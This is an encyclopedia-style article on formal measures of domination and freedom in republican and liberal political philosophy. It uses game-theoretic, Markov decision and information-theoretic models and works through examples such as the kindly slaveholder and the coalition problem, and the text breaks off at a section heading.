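# Formal measures of domination and of dependence on another's control

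## What it means to depend on another's will

Domination is being subject to another agent's insufficiently constrained power to interfere, whether or not that agent ever uses it. Interference here means an intentional act that removes, worsens or misrepresents someone's options. The word comes from the Roman term *dominatio*, which described the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will, as the philosopher Philip Pettit recounts in *Domination and Subordination* (2026).

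Political philosophers care about domination mainly because of what it implies for freedom. Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958) gave the best-known statement of the view that freedom is non-interference, meaning that people are free to the degree that no one else obstructs what they do. Berlin recognized that, on this view, a despot who leaves his subjects alone leaves them free, because freedom depends on how far control reaches and has no necessary connection with who holds it. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner reject that conclusion and have revived an older tradition, usually called republican, in which freedom is non-domination. In *Liberty as Independence*, Skinner holds that we must ask whether someone is a free person, meaning not subject to anyone's arbitrary power, before it makes sense to ask which of her choices are open.

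The standard example is a slave with a kindly owner. The owner may legally whip or confine her as he pleases, but he never does, and she spends her days much as she likes. If freedom is non-interference, she is largely free, and she becomes freer as she gets better at reading his moods and pleasing him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* treats this implication as a reason to look for a different definition. If freedom is non-domination, she is unfree throughout, because everything she does depends on his permission. Berlin pictured a free choice as a set of open doors. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds that there must be no doorkeeper able to shut them. Some critics reply that this is only an indirect way of asking how secure people are against interference, and the dispute depends on how to treat interference that is possible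 but unlikely.

### The parts of the definition

Frank Lovett (2010), in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, defines people as dominated to the extent that they depend on a social relationship in which someone else wields arbitrary power over them. Pettit starts from a single choice, in which a person choosing among options X, Y and Z is dominated insofar as another agent can interfere at will, or more or less at will. His example is an employer who could fire an employee for her political opinions but lets her say what she likes at election time. She speaks without interference, but whether she can do so ultimately depends on the employer's will. In *Preserving Republican Freedom*, Lovett and Pettit (2019) define a person as free in a choice to the degree that nobody else can interfere in it at will without being subject to control.

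Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, breaks definitions of this kind into four conditions.

Depending on another's will requires a social relationship, meaning that what one party does depends partly on what the other does. This excludes storms and diseases, which can ruin a person's life without anyone dominating that person.

One party must also have power over the other. Blunt requires an imbalance of power, as Lovett did in 2010. But the philosopher Andreas Schmidt has since argued that two evenly matched gunslingers, either of whom could kill the other by drawing first, dominate each other. Lovett now agrees and no longer requires inequality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018).

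Dependence is the condition that the weaker party cannot easily leave. Blunt notes that it is enough for leaving to require an unreasonable sacrifice, even if leaving is possible. A worker who could start an equally good job tomorrow depends very little on her present employer. This condition may not be separate from the previous one, since much of the power people have over others comes from controlling something the others cannot get elsewhere.

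Finally, the power must lack adequate constraint, which is what republicans mean by calling it arbitrary. Pettit warns against confusing an arbitrary power of interference, which is an unchecked power, with a power of arbitrary interference, which would be a power to interfere for bad reasons. Whether a power is unchecked is a descriptive question. An owner who punished his slaves only when they deserved it would still hold arbitrary power. Accounts differ on whether the power must be constrained by rules, by interests or by the subject's own control.

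Power over someone differs from power to do something. A person has power to do whatever she can bring about if she tries. She has power over another person when she can alter what that person would otherwise choose, for instance by attaching a penalty to it. A kindly owner's slave may have a good deal of power to do things, such as read, earn a little money and visit her friends. Her owner's power over her is still intact, and a measure that counted only what she can do would not capture that power. Pettit adds that power over someone requires knowledge. An agent who has the means to interfere but does not know it is unable to interfere, and so does not dominate. The slave does not need to know about the power to be unfree. If she discovered years later that someone had held such power over her, she would be right to conclude that she had been unfree.

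Domination also differs from harm. Lovett and Pettit grant that the subject of a kindly master may be better off than the subject of a cruel one, but she suffers domination in the same sense. Harm can also occur without domination. On Pettit's account, a burglary victim can remain a free person, provided that the law protects her as well as it protects everyone else. One objection to separating the two so sharply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if Columbus had sailed around the Americas, fully able to destroy the societies there, but had never landed, it would be strange to call this European domination. The example shows that ordinary usage leans towards power that someone has exercised. It is a weaker reason for combining domination and harm in one measure, since that measure would improve whenever a master treated his subjects more kindly, even if his power over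 them stayed the same.

### Four demands on a measure

Two of the demands come from *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019). Its "republican constraint" is that a republican conception of freedom must capture three distinctive intuitions: that the subject of a benevolent master is unfree, that freedom depends on institutions, and that it requires popular control over at least some public officials. The first implies that a measure should count the kindly owner's slave as dominated. The paper's "pragmatic constraint" is that the conception must have critical force without being hopelessly demanding, so a measure should not count everyone as dominated.

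A slave whose master never interferes counts as dominated only if unused power is enough for domination. But unused power is everywhere. A muscular neighbour could knock most people down, and a persuasive friend could talk the gullible out of their savings. If such abilities are enough, domination is a permanent feature of social life, and it makes little sense to treat it as an injustice. This is known as the problem of "cheap domination".

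A third demand is that a measure separate domination from legitimate reliance, which is dependence on another's action without domination. A patient on the operating table needs her surgeon's goodwill at least as badly as a slave needs her owner's, so the degree of need cannot distinguish the two cases. Feminist critics have made the same point about caregivers, who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it but would never do so. Pettit has accepted that in a state of nature, without law, even caring parents dominate their children. But a caregiver who faces prosecution for abuse can no longer interfere as she pleases, even though she physically could. A measure needs a way to represent the difference that law makes.

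The last demand is that a measure should admit of degrees. Suppose a reform takes away an owner's right to whip his slaves and leaves him all his other rights. They are still slaves, but they are less at his mercy than before, and a measure that only answers yes or no would show no change. Pettit lists five respects in which domination of a choice can vary:

- how congenial the powerful agent finds interfering;
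- whether the ability comes from a passing opportunity, as a mugger's does, or from a lasting advantage;
- whether the agent exercises it;
- whether it allows the agent to remove an option, penalise it or misrepresent it;
- how many obstacles stand in the way, and how serious they are.

The first item is awkward because it seems to make the calculation depend on the owner's kindness again. Pettit has answered elsewhere that inner restraints reduce domination only when they disable the agent, as a deep-seated neurosis might.

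Pettit prefers a threshold to adding up scores of this kind. Under his "eyeball test", people are free persons if they can look others in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of their power to interfere. *Freedom in the well-ordered republic* (2025) makes the related criticism that Lovett's theory concentrates too exclusively on free choices and should make room for free persons. A threshold is useful for deciding when a society has done enough, but comparing two reforms that both fall short requires a measure of degree.

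### Games, strategies and equilibria

Attempts to meet these demands borrow their mathematics mostly from game theory, the theory of sequential decisions and information theory.

A game, in the mathematical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each, the order in which they move, and a payoff for each player from every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers that express how much a player prefers one outcome to another. A strategy is a plan for what a player will do at every point where she might have to move. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would do better by changing only her own.

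Ingham and Lovett model the owner and the slave with a small game. The slave would like to do something, such as walk into town. The owner moves first and either refrains or intervenes, for example by ordering his foreman to punish her if she goes. Intervening lowers his payoff by *c*, and her staying at home raises it by *v*. With *c* = 1 and *v* = 3, the payoffs are as follows, with his listed first.

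| | She goes | She stays |
|---|---|---|
| He intervenes | −1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| He refrains | 0, 2 | 3, 1 |

We solve such a game by working backwards. If he has intervened, going gives her 0 and staying gives her 1, so she stays. If he has refrained, going gives her 2 and staying gives her 1, so she goes. He can foresee both replies, so he knows that intervening will bring him 2 and refraining will bring him 0, and he intervenes.

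If the owner is now kind, he does not mind where she walks, so *v* = 0. Intervening would bring him −1 and refraining brings 0, so he refrains and she goes to town. Only his preferences have changed; her payoffs and the moves available to both of them are the same as before.

The first version of the game, where *v* = 3, has another equilibrium. Suppose she plans to go whatever he does. Punishment would then not change what she does, so his best reply is to refrain. Neither would gain by switching alone, as the definition above requires. But if the foreman had his orders, she would not carry out her plan, because she would be better off at home. Ingham and Lovett exclude such cases by assuming that players choose what is best for them at every point in the game, including points they never reach.

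Even with that assumption, a game can have several equilibria. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left and equally safe if both keep right, so the payoffs don't determine which side they will choose. This matters when the possible dominator is a group whose members would have to act together.

### Markov decision processes

In a series of choices, earlier ones open or close later ones. The usual model for this is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and, for every state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Usually the model also has rewards, which are numbers that measure how good each step is for the agent. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

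A woman stands in a corridor in front of a stiff door. There are two states, corridor and room. In the corridor she can push or wait. Each push gets her into the room with probability 1/2, waiting leaves her where she is, and once in the room she stays there. Under the policy "always wait" she never gets in, while under "always push" she is in the room after two steps with probability 3/4 and after three with probability 7/8.

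To compare policies by a single number, we can give her a reward of 1 when she enters, multiplied by 0.9 for each step of delay. *V* is the expected reward from always pushing. Half the time she gets 1 at once. Otherwise she is back where she started, one step later. So *V* = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × *V*, which gives *V* ≈ 0.91. Always waiting has an expected reward of 0.

Now suppose the door opens at every push, but Pettit's doorkeeper stands behind it and can hold it shut whenever he likes. Two agents' actions now jointly determine the next state, so the model is a Markov game. An analyst might simplify it by treating the doorkeeper's policy as fixed, which makes his behavior part of the transition probabilities. If he never holds the door shut, the result is the same Markov decision process as for a well-oiled door with no doorkeeper. Any measure computed from that process alone will give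 a slave whose kindly owner never interferes the same score as a free person. To distinguish the two, a measure must also depend on other policies the doorkeeper could have followed.

### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Information theory, which the American engineer Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a way to express influence as a quantity. It begins with entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a variable *X* takes each value *x* with probability *p(x)*, its entropy is

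H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to guess, and a two-headed coin has none.

Mutual information is how much, in bits, knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It equals the entropy of *Y* minus the average entropy that *Y* still has once *X* is known:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

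A channel is anything that turns inputs into outputs with fixed probabilities. Its capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any way of choosing the inputs can produce.

A light switch is a simple channel, with its position as the input and the lamp's state as the output. Suppose the switch always works, so up turns the lamp on and down leaves it dark. If someone chooses up and down equally often, the lamp's state has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the switch's position removes all of that uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore 1 bit, the maximum for any two-position switch. If the switch never works and the lamp stays dark, there is no uncertainty to remove, and the capacity is 0.

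Suppose now that the switch works half the time, so that up lights the lamp with probability 1/2 and down always leaves it dark. If up and down are chosen equally often, the lamp is on a quarter of the time and its entropy is about 0.81 bits. There is no uncertainty about the lamp when the switch is known to be down and one bit when it is known to be up, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits. The mutual information is therefore about 0.81 − 0.50 = 0.31 bits. Choosing up only two times in five raises it slightly, to about 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32 bits. This is the maximum, and so the switch's capacity.

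Unlike capacity, mutual information depends on how people use a channel. If nobody ever touches a perfect switch, the mutual information between switch and lamp is 0, but the capacity is still 1 bit. Researchers measure an agent's "empowerment" as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what happens to it later. The owner's orders can also be treated as a channel. If his slave would obey either "go" or "stay", the capacity from his orders to her movements is 1 bit. If he is kind and always says "go", the mutual information is 0, but the capacity stays the same.

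## The kindly slaveholder: counting interference that is possible but unlikely

Republicans hold that an owner's power makes his slave unfree, however unlikely he is to use it. The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the liberal view that freedom is non-interference. They think possible interference reduces the slave's freedom only in proportion to its probability, and they have proposed ways to measure the reduction.

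### Counting combinations of actions

Carter and Kramer start from "pure negative" freedom, on which a person is unfree to do something only if someone else has made it impossible for her. *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (Carter 2013) gives the example of a garden wall. If Carter's neighbour builds a wall three metres high that Carter cannot climb, he is unfree to enter the garden. If the wall is two metres high and he can scramble over it with huge effort, he is free to enter. He is even free to enter if the neighbour opens a door in the wall and credibly threatens to kill him if he walks through it.

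Carter excludes threats because they work in the same way as offers. Offering a driver $10,000 not to park in a certain space will normally keep her out more reliably than threatening her with a $10 fine. Few liberals would say that the offer takes away her freedom to park there, so Carter thinks they should not say that the fine does either.

On this view, a slave is free to do things her owner would whip her for, so the view seems to miss most of what is wrong with her situation. Carter and Kramer answer that a person's overall freedom depends on which actions she can perform in combination. The man at the garden door is free to walk through it and free to go home for dinner, but if the threat is genuine, he is not free to do both. The philosopher Joel Feinberg compared a person's liberties to railway lines, where each choice of track opens some routes and closes others.

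Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, apply the idea to people who avoid interference by currying favour with someone powerful. A slave in this position can do mostly as she likes, and she can stop flattering her owner, but she cannot do both at once. A free person can, so the slave has fewer combinations of actions open to her, even if she never tries the missing ones.

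In its simple form, the measure is F/(F + U), where F is the number of things a person is free to do and U is the number that other people prevent her from doing. Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, explains that Carter keeps these numbers finite by dividing space and time into a grid of equal regions and counting the occupation of one region as one action, however many descriptions it has. Writing on a sheet of paper and doing homework can then be the same action. The measure uses probabilities when it is uncertain whether an action is open. Huseynli says that someone who is trapped behind a door with a seven-digit combination lock and has one attempt at it is free to leave with a probability of 0.0000001.

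In an invented example, a slave can go to market or stay at home, and she can bow to her owner or not. He lets her do as she likes so long as she bows, but if she sets off for market without bowing, he will stop her with probability 0.9.

| Combination | Probability that nobody stops her |
|---|---|
| Market, bowing | 1 |
| Market, not bowing | 0.1 |
| Home, bowing | 1 |
| Home, not bowing | 1 |

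The average is 3.1/4 = 0.775. In the fraction, each combination adds to F the probability that it is open and adds the remainder to U, so F = 3.1 and U = 0.9. Someone whom nobody would ever stop scores 1. Bowing every morning does not raise the slave's score, because the measure includes the combination she avoids. This answers the republican complaint that slaves would count as freer if they pleased their owners.

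Carter and Kramer actually propose counting a much larger set of combinations, extending far into the future, so an owner who locked his slave up for a month would remove an enormous number of them at once. Carter wants the measure to be purely empirical, so no combination gets extra weight because it matters more to the slave. Kramer counts something as a freedom only if the person is able to do it, whereas Carter counts everything that nobody else prevents. If the slave were too ill to walk, Carter would still call her free to go to market with a bow, while Kramer would call her neither free nor unfree to go. Huseynli suggests counting only unfreedoms, which would give the slave a score of −0.9. As long as the set of combinations stays fixed, this ranks people in the same order as Carter's fraction.

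### An owner who does not care

Now suppose the owner is indifferent to bowing and would stop her with probability 0.01. Her score rises to 3.99/4 = 0.9975. She is still his property and he could change his mind tomorrow, but by this measure she is almost completely free. She gets the same score as a woman who belongs to nobody but has a quarrelsome neighbour with a one in a hundred chance of blocking her way when she fails to greet him.

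Carter and Shnayderman accept that a slave could in principle be virtually as free as anyone else, but they call the scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic". Her owner would have to be extremely unlikely to sell her, give her away, die without having arranged for her release, or interfere in any of the futures open to her. In the example, suppose she has a one-in-five chance of soon belonging to a harsher owner, who would stop her with probability 0.9. The probability of being stopped becomes 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.188, and her score falls to about 0.953.

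So the measure does capture much of what republicans dislike about slavery. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, notes that the liberal and republican definitions might lead to equivalent judgements either because domination and a loss of negative freedom are ultimately the same thing or because they are different things that usually occur together. Kramer has argued that anyone who wants to make the use of oppressive power unlikely should normally try to stop people from accumulating it. Moen (2020), in *The Republican Dilemma*, likewise concludes that promoting the kind of protection Pettit wants also promotes pure negative freedom.

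If that is right, liberals and republicans can support the same laws. But a correlation between power and interference is not enough for a measure of domination, because the measure's accuracy matters most in cases where the correlation fails. The indifferent owner has as much power as a cruel one, but Carter and Kramer's measure captures almost none of it.

### Possible or probable interference

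In *Freedom from Fear* (2007), Robert Goodin and Frank Jackson imagine wanting to paint their house white in a city that prohibits it. They say it would be foolish to start fearing interference only when the constable knocks with handcuffs in his hand, but premature to fear it whenever there is some chance that he might appear. They distinguish three views of freedom, which Goldwater quotes in *Freedom and Actual Interference* (2020). Actualists define freedom as the absence of actual external impediments to action, possibilists as the absence of possible ones, and probabilists as the absence of probable ones. Goodin and Jackson are probabilists. The slave of the indifferent owner is free on the actualist view and unfree on the possibilist view, while a probabilist has to say that she is free, or nearly so.

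Pettit replied in 2008 with a position called "bounded probabilism", which *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* (2021) explains. When someone already has the power to interfere, the mere possibility that they will use it makes others unfree, so the owner's indifference does not make his slave free. When nobody has that power yet, freedom depends on how likely someone is to acquire it. A free woman's neighbour might one day manage to enslave her, but she remains free as long as that is very unlikely.

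Pettit also puts the idea in terms of conditional probabilities. He asks how likely a person is to get her way given each attitude others might have towards her, and he wants these probabilities to be about the same whether or not the attitudes are likely. Suppose a slave and a free woman each want to go to market without bowing to anyone.

| | If the other person is friendly | If the other person is hostile |
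|---|---|---|
| Slave, facing her owner | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Free woman, facing her neighbour | 0.99 | 0.95 |

A hostile owner can stop her at no cost to himself, while a hostile neighbour would risk arrest. If both men are 99.9 per cent certain to stay friendly, the slave gets to market with an overall probability of about 0.989 and the free woman with about 0.990. On average there is hardly any difference between them. But when the other person turns hostile, the slave's chances collapse and the free woman's barely change. (A measure that looked only at what each woman could secure in the worst case would give what is called her guaranteed value.)

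This comparison shows the unused power that the average hides, without treating the free woman as perfectly safe. It doesn't specify how hostile the neighbour can be before his hostility no longer counts. If he hated her enough to accept ten years in prison, he could stop her as surely as the owner could.

### Preferences as possible worlds

The philosopher Christian List has made the idea of varying other people's attitudes precise. List (2005), in *Republican Freedom and the Rule of Law*, treats a possible world as one combination of the preferences that everyone in a society might have. A constitution is a rule that assigns to each combination a ranking of the options for society as a whole, which settles what happens. Person *i* is free to choose between *x* and *y* in a particular world if the following holds there:

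F(*i*,*x*,*y*) means that if *i* prefers *x* to *y*, then society does too, and if *i* prefers *y* to *x*, then society does too.

List identifies liberal freedom with F(i,x,y) in the actual world and republican freedom with □F(i,x,y), where the box means "in every possible world, given the constitution in place".

List's example is a slave named Henry, whose master lets him choose between *x* and *y*. Let *x* be going to market and *y* staying at home. Suppose that under slavery the master's preference decides the outcome unless the master is indifferent, in which case Henry's does. The table gives the outcome in each of the six possible worlds.

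| | Master prefers market | Master prefers home | Master is indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry prefers market | Market | Home | Market |
| Henry prefers home | Market | Home | Home |

Henry gets what he prefers in four of the six worlds. In two of those four, he does so only because his master happens to want the same thing, and he would not get his way if he changed his mind. List points out that F(i,x,y) can be read more strictly, so that Henry must still get his way if his own preference changes and everyone else's stays the same. Only the two worlds with an indifferent master meet that condition. On either reading, □F(i,x,y) is false, so Henry lacks republican freedom however probable an indifferent master is. If Henry were a citizen whose own preference always decided the outcome, he would get his way in all six worlds.

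In List's model, a person's capability set contains the options open to her in one world, and her rights set contains those open to her in all relevant worlds. He compares a rich country under a generous absolute ruler with a poor constitutional republic. The ruler's subjects have large capability sets but empty rights sets, while the republic's citizens have fewer options but are guaranteed them by law. The size of the rights set can represent degrees of domination, since a reform can guarantee one more option while leaving others that the master can still take away.

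Guaranteeing options in every possible world is very demanding, as List shows by adapting a theorem of the economist Amartya Sen. Suppose that Ann must always be able to decide between *x* and *y*, and Ben between *v* and *w*. Society must also prefer one option to another whenever everyone does (the Pareto principle). Now suppose that Ann ranks the options *w*, *x*, *y*, *v* from best to worst, while Ben ranks them *y*, *v*, *w*, *x*. Ann's freedom requires society to put *x* above *y*, and Ben's requires it to put *v* above *w*. Both prefer *w* to *x* and *y* to *v*, so society must rank those pairs the same way. Society must therefore put *w* above *x*, *x* above *y*, *y* above *v* and *v* above *w*. No ranking can contain such a circle, so no constitution can meet all three requirements in that world.

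List considers several responses. Republicans could give up the Pareto principle or hope that people's preferences never conflict in this way. They could also settle for making such conflicts improbable, but then they would be relying on other people's attitudes again, which is what they object to in the slave's case.

### How much to protect, and how securely

List concludes that the scope of freedom (how many options people have) trades off against its robustness (how securely they have them). In his practical example, poor people might have more options under flourishing private charity than under a welfare state, but those options would depend on donors' goodwill.

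Moen (2024), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, argues that protecting one person means stopping others from interfering with her, which is itself interference. An electric fence around an estate, for example, protects the owner but keeps everyone else off the land. Moen uses "scope" for the kinds of interference that count as making someone unfree. If every kind counts, protection always makes somebody less free. Even if very few kinds count, complete protection is impossible, because there is always some combination of preferences under which someone would get past the protection.

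Republicans allow for protection by not counting all interference as a loss of freedom. When Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast, he is unfree to steer the ship on the pure negative view. Pettit disagrees, because the crew are carrying out Ulysses' own instructions. He extends this to a state whose citizens control it, so a fair law against burglary does not make the would-be burglar unfree. But he doesn't say exactly how much protection is enough. He has written that the relevant range of possible worlds is "discernible only on an intuitive, context-sensitive basis", and for that reason Moen finds republican freedom vague, though possible.

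List and Laura Valentini tried in 2016 to combine the demanding parts of both views. They define "freedom as independence" as the absence of any interference by others, justified or not, across a range of nearby possible worlds. They argue that someone serving a prison sentence under a fair law is still unfree and can ask for a justification, so a definition of freedom should count her imprisonment as a loss of freedom. The slave of a non-interfering master is also unfree, since there is always a nearby world in which he interferes.

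### Mark's nap

Carter and Shnayderman argue that freedom as independence would leave nobody free to do anything. They imagine a man, Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. She has no wish to stab him, just as the kindly master has no wish to interfere with his slave, but either could do so simply by deciding to. If a world in which the master interferes counts as nearby, so does one in which Mark's wife stabs him. Death would prevent Mark from doing anything, so if the slave is unfree in everything she does, Mark is too. The same is true of anyone who crosses a road in front of a driver or eats what a waiter brings.

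List and Valentini allow that freedom as independence could come in degrees, but Carter and Shnayderman reply that this would not help, because Mark would still score no better than the slave. And if Mark has no freedom, an actual attack cannot take any away, so he is as unfree while his wife peacefully reads a book as he would be if she were standing over him with the knife.

One response is that the law permits the master to interfere but forbids the stabbing. Carter and Shnayderman say that List and Valentini cannot rely on this, because they count any constraint that needs justification, whether or not the law permits it. Even if they counted only permitted interference, Mark would have less freedom than seems plausible, since his wife may lawfully get to the bathroom before him and his neighbour may mow the lawn during his nap. This last point seems weaker, because waiting for the bathroom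 restricts Mark far less than being unfree in everything would, and a measure of degree could easily reflect that.

A better republican response is that only power someone can use with impunity counts. Mark's wife would go to prison for using her power, but the master would not. As Moen notes, however, criminals often escape punishment, so impunity has to be a matter of degree. Pettit's own standard is that people should be protected well enough to have no good reason for anxiety. Republican freedom therefore does depend partly on the probability that the law will be enforced, which need not fall when Mark's wife is in a bad mood.

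The same consideration casts doubt on the claim that Mark's protection is no more robust than the slave's. A master will interfere in any world where he has even a slight preference for doing so, whereas Mark's wife will stab him only in worlds where she wants to badly enough to risk prison. If worlds are combinations of preferences, as in List's model, there should be many more worlds where the master interferes than worlds where Mark's wife stabs him. This is not enough to defend freedom as independence, which also counts the prison that deters her as a loss of freedom.

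Carter and Shnayderman think the appeal to impunity does not rule out the threat that some group might take over the state, leaving nobody to punish it. Whether such a group dominates anyone before it organises is a separate problem about collective action.

Their last example concerns the Patriot Act, which gave the American government wide security powers. List and Valentini discuss Joe, a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota. Carter and Shnayderman compare him with Musa, a devout Muslim from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics in the United States. They argue that the law affects both men equally if freedom is understood as independence. Musa is much less free than Joe on the liberal measure, because officials are far more likely to use the powers against him. The importance of this difference is hard to deny, and a measure of domination that ignores probability will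 miss it.

Moen argues that a society cannot even have more or less freedom as independence. If every kind of interference counts, any extra protection brings new interference. If protection has to be complete, everyone scores zero. And if we seek the best balance between protection and interference, we arrive at the measure of overall freedom that Carter and Kramer already use. The first argument proves less than Moen wants. If a fence makes Ann more secure and Ben less free, they cannot both have all they might want, but we can still measure how much each has gained or lost.

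### The lucky slave and the distant general

Philosophers often call the slave of a non-interfering owner the "lucky slave", and Goldwater argues that no such slave can exist. Prison walls interfere with a prisoner even when he sits still; otherwise he could free himself by not moving. Similarly, if the law against theft interfered with people only when the police arrested them, anyone could become free to steal by never stealing. Goldwater describes both cases as actual interference with a possible choice, as distinct from possible interference with an actual choice. Since being a slave entails being interfered with in this sense, a slave's unfreedom does not depend on how likely her owner is to act.

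This argument is convincing for choices that the law denies to every slave, such as leaving her owner for good. It applies less clearly to her walk to market. The law of slavery doesn't forbid the walk but leaves the decision to her owner, and if he is indifferent, she can go. A prison wall, by contrast, stops everyone who tries to walk through it. The argument is also harder to apply to powers without legal backing, such as those of a gang leader who is fond of one of his neighbours.

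Republicans face the opposite difficulty with threats so remote that nobody notices them. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who spent the 1990s keeping a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby. Gaus granted that the general made him a little less secure than he had supposed, but found it absurd to add that he was also less free, and that he became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

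Lovett's definition avoids the problem because it requires a social relationship for domination, and Gaus had none with the general. *Distant threats* (2021) rejects this solution, arguing that people can be dominated by someone they are unaware of. It accepts that the general made others unfree, and treats the case as evidence that something was badly wrong with institutions that let one man control such weapons. On this reading, robustness mainly tests citizens' protections and only indirectly measures their individual choices.

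That is a large concession, since a single hobbyist could then dominate most of the world. But it does not make domination inescapable, because a government can take away a general's missiles, even though it could not take away everything one person might use to kill another.

### How the measures compare

The table applies the four demands on a measure of domination to the main proposals.

| | Counts the kindly owner's slave as dominated | Avoids counting everyone as dominated | Separates domination from legitimate reliance | Allows degrees |
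|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carter and Kramer's overall freedom | Only so far as interference is likely | Yes | No | Yes |
| Goodin and Jackson's probabilism | No, if interference is improbable | Yes | No | Only with a scale of probability |
| Pettit's bounded probabilism | Yes | Yes, if likely punishment is enough | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, but without an exact scale |
| List's freedom in every possible world | Yes | Only if some preferences are excluded | No | Yes, by the size of the rights set |
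| List and Valentini's freedom as independence | Yes | No, if Carter and Shnayderman are right | No | Disputed |

The third demand is the hardest to meet. Suppose the chance that a surgeon will deliberately kill her patient on the operating table is one in a million. If an exceptionally placid owner were equally unlikely to harm his slave, a measure based on probability would treat the two threats alike. List's model, taken literally, also treats them alike, because there is a combination of preferences in which the surgeon wants her patient dead. The two cases differ in whether the interference would be arbitrary, a question List deliberately leaves aside.

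Pettit's conditional probabilities do better. If the surgeon came to hate her patient, colleagues in the room could still stop her and courts could still convict her, so he would probably still be safe. A slave whose owner came to hate her would have no such protection. Turning this into a number requires specifying how much hatred to allow for and how reliable the colleagues and courts must be.

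## Strangers at a restaurant door: when a group that could interfere dominates

A surgeon's colleagues can protect a patient if the surgeon turns against her, but they could also join the surgeon. The political scientist Keith Dowding generalized this worry in 2011 and called it the coalition problem. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that whatever a person wants to do, some group of other people could always stop her.

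Suppose a woman walks up to a restaurant with 20 customers inside. Those customers can form more than a million groups of two or more, and most of these groups could block the door. If unused power is enough for domination, every group that could block the door dominates her. Republicans can't answer that the customers are very unlikely to block her way, because they reject the same answer about a kindly slave owner.

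### Groups that are agents

Christian List and Philip Pettit proposed a solution in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Only agents can dominate, and a group is an agent only if its members have organised themselves to form consistent judgements, keep to coherent purposes and coordinate their actions. A company meets this description. A room full of students usually doesn't, even if they all dislike their professor and could drive him off campus by acting together. It would be different if they had agreed to drive him off the next time he set a surprise quiz.

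Pettit accepts that a crowd might one day turn itself into a group agent. Under his bounded probabilism, that prospect reduces people's freedom only to the extent that it is probable.

This proposal handles the restaurant case, but a lynch mob can form in minutes without any settled procedure for making decisions. The proposal also creates a problem for republicans, who rely on a group that isn't an agent to keep the government under control.

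### Simpson's dilemma

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, the philosopher Thomas Simpson (2017) uses that reliance to argue that nobody can be free in the republican sense.

1. Anyone with the power to interfere in a person's life dominates her unless something outside his own will controls him. Kindness and conscience are not enough.
2. The state has this power, so people are free only if someone controls the state.
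3. In the end only the citizens can do that, through their readiness to protest, disobey and, at the limit, revolt.
4. The citizens are not a group agent, since they have no way of settling their disagreements as a body except through the state itself. They have power over the state only because they could act together.
5. If that is enough to give citizens power, it is enough for any other collection of people who could overpower someone by acting together.
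6. Only other people could hold such collections in check, and those people could combine against her too. Some group therefore always dominates everyone.

Republicans could reject the fifth step by saying that people have no joint power until they organise. But then the citizens have no power over the state, and the state dominates them.

Simpson defends the idea of joint power with Pettit's example of holidaymakers on a beach who could form a human chain to reach a struggling swimmer. None of them could rescue him alone, but even before they formed the chain, it would be wrong to say they couldn't save him.

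He then imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could overpower her, though none could do so alone. If one is hostile and two are kind, each of the kind ones dominates her, because she would suffer if either changed his mind. If all three are kind, no single change of mind would hurt her. Nobody therefore dominates her under a test that Simpson takes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny, which varies one person's will at a time. Simpson thinks this is wrong because she still has reason to flatter all three. He adds a test that varies the wills of the whole group together, and the three masters do dominate her under that test.

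His real-world parallel is a Dalit, a member of the castes once treated as untouchable, who draws water from a village well that higher castes also use. The other villagers could attack him together. Even if they have all come to reject the caste system, only their convictions stop them, and republicans don't count convictions as protection against domination.

Simpson concludes that freedom must depend partly on other people's virtue. If he is right, republicans lose their main reason for calling the kindly owner's slave unfree, because the owner's virtue might be enough of a restraint.

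### What it takes to be able to interfere

Ingham and Lovett reply that a group can lack the ability to do something even though it is possible for its members to do it. They begin with one person, in their game between the owner and the slave. The owner can rationally intervene if *v*, his gain from the slave staying at home, is at least as large as the cost *c*.

The cost *c* is part of the owner's circumstances, while *v* describes only his preferences. *v* can be any number, and game theorists call each possible value a "type". With *c* = 1, an owner of type 3 intervenes, an owner of type 0.5 doesn't think it worth the trouble, and an owner of type −2 would rather she went out.

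On Ingham and Lovett's definition, A has the ability to frustrate B's choice if two conditions hold:

- if A intervenes, B will give up the action even though she would otherwise prefer it;
- if A wants B not to do it, and cares enough, A will intervene.

A kindly owner meets both, because the second condition concerns what he would do if his preferences were different. But so does a flatmate who is strong enough to lock B in her room. Ingham and Lovett therefore add that A dominates B only if his ability is insufficiently constrained, which depends on the set of types that would use it:

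P = {v : v ≥ c}.

The constraint is sufficient if every type in P is "ignorable". A set of types is ignorable if nobody would act significantly differently if it became common knowledge that A's type is not in the set. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

Ingham and Lovett contrast this "moderate" republicanism with a "strong" version in which no possible type is ignorable. The strong version makes everyone unfree, and they think List and Valentini's freedom as independence does too.

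### A lawn, a prison sentence and a husband's permission

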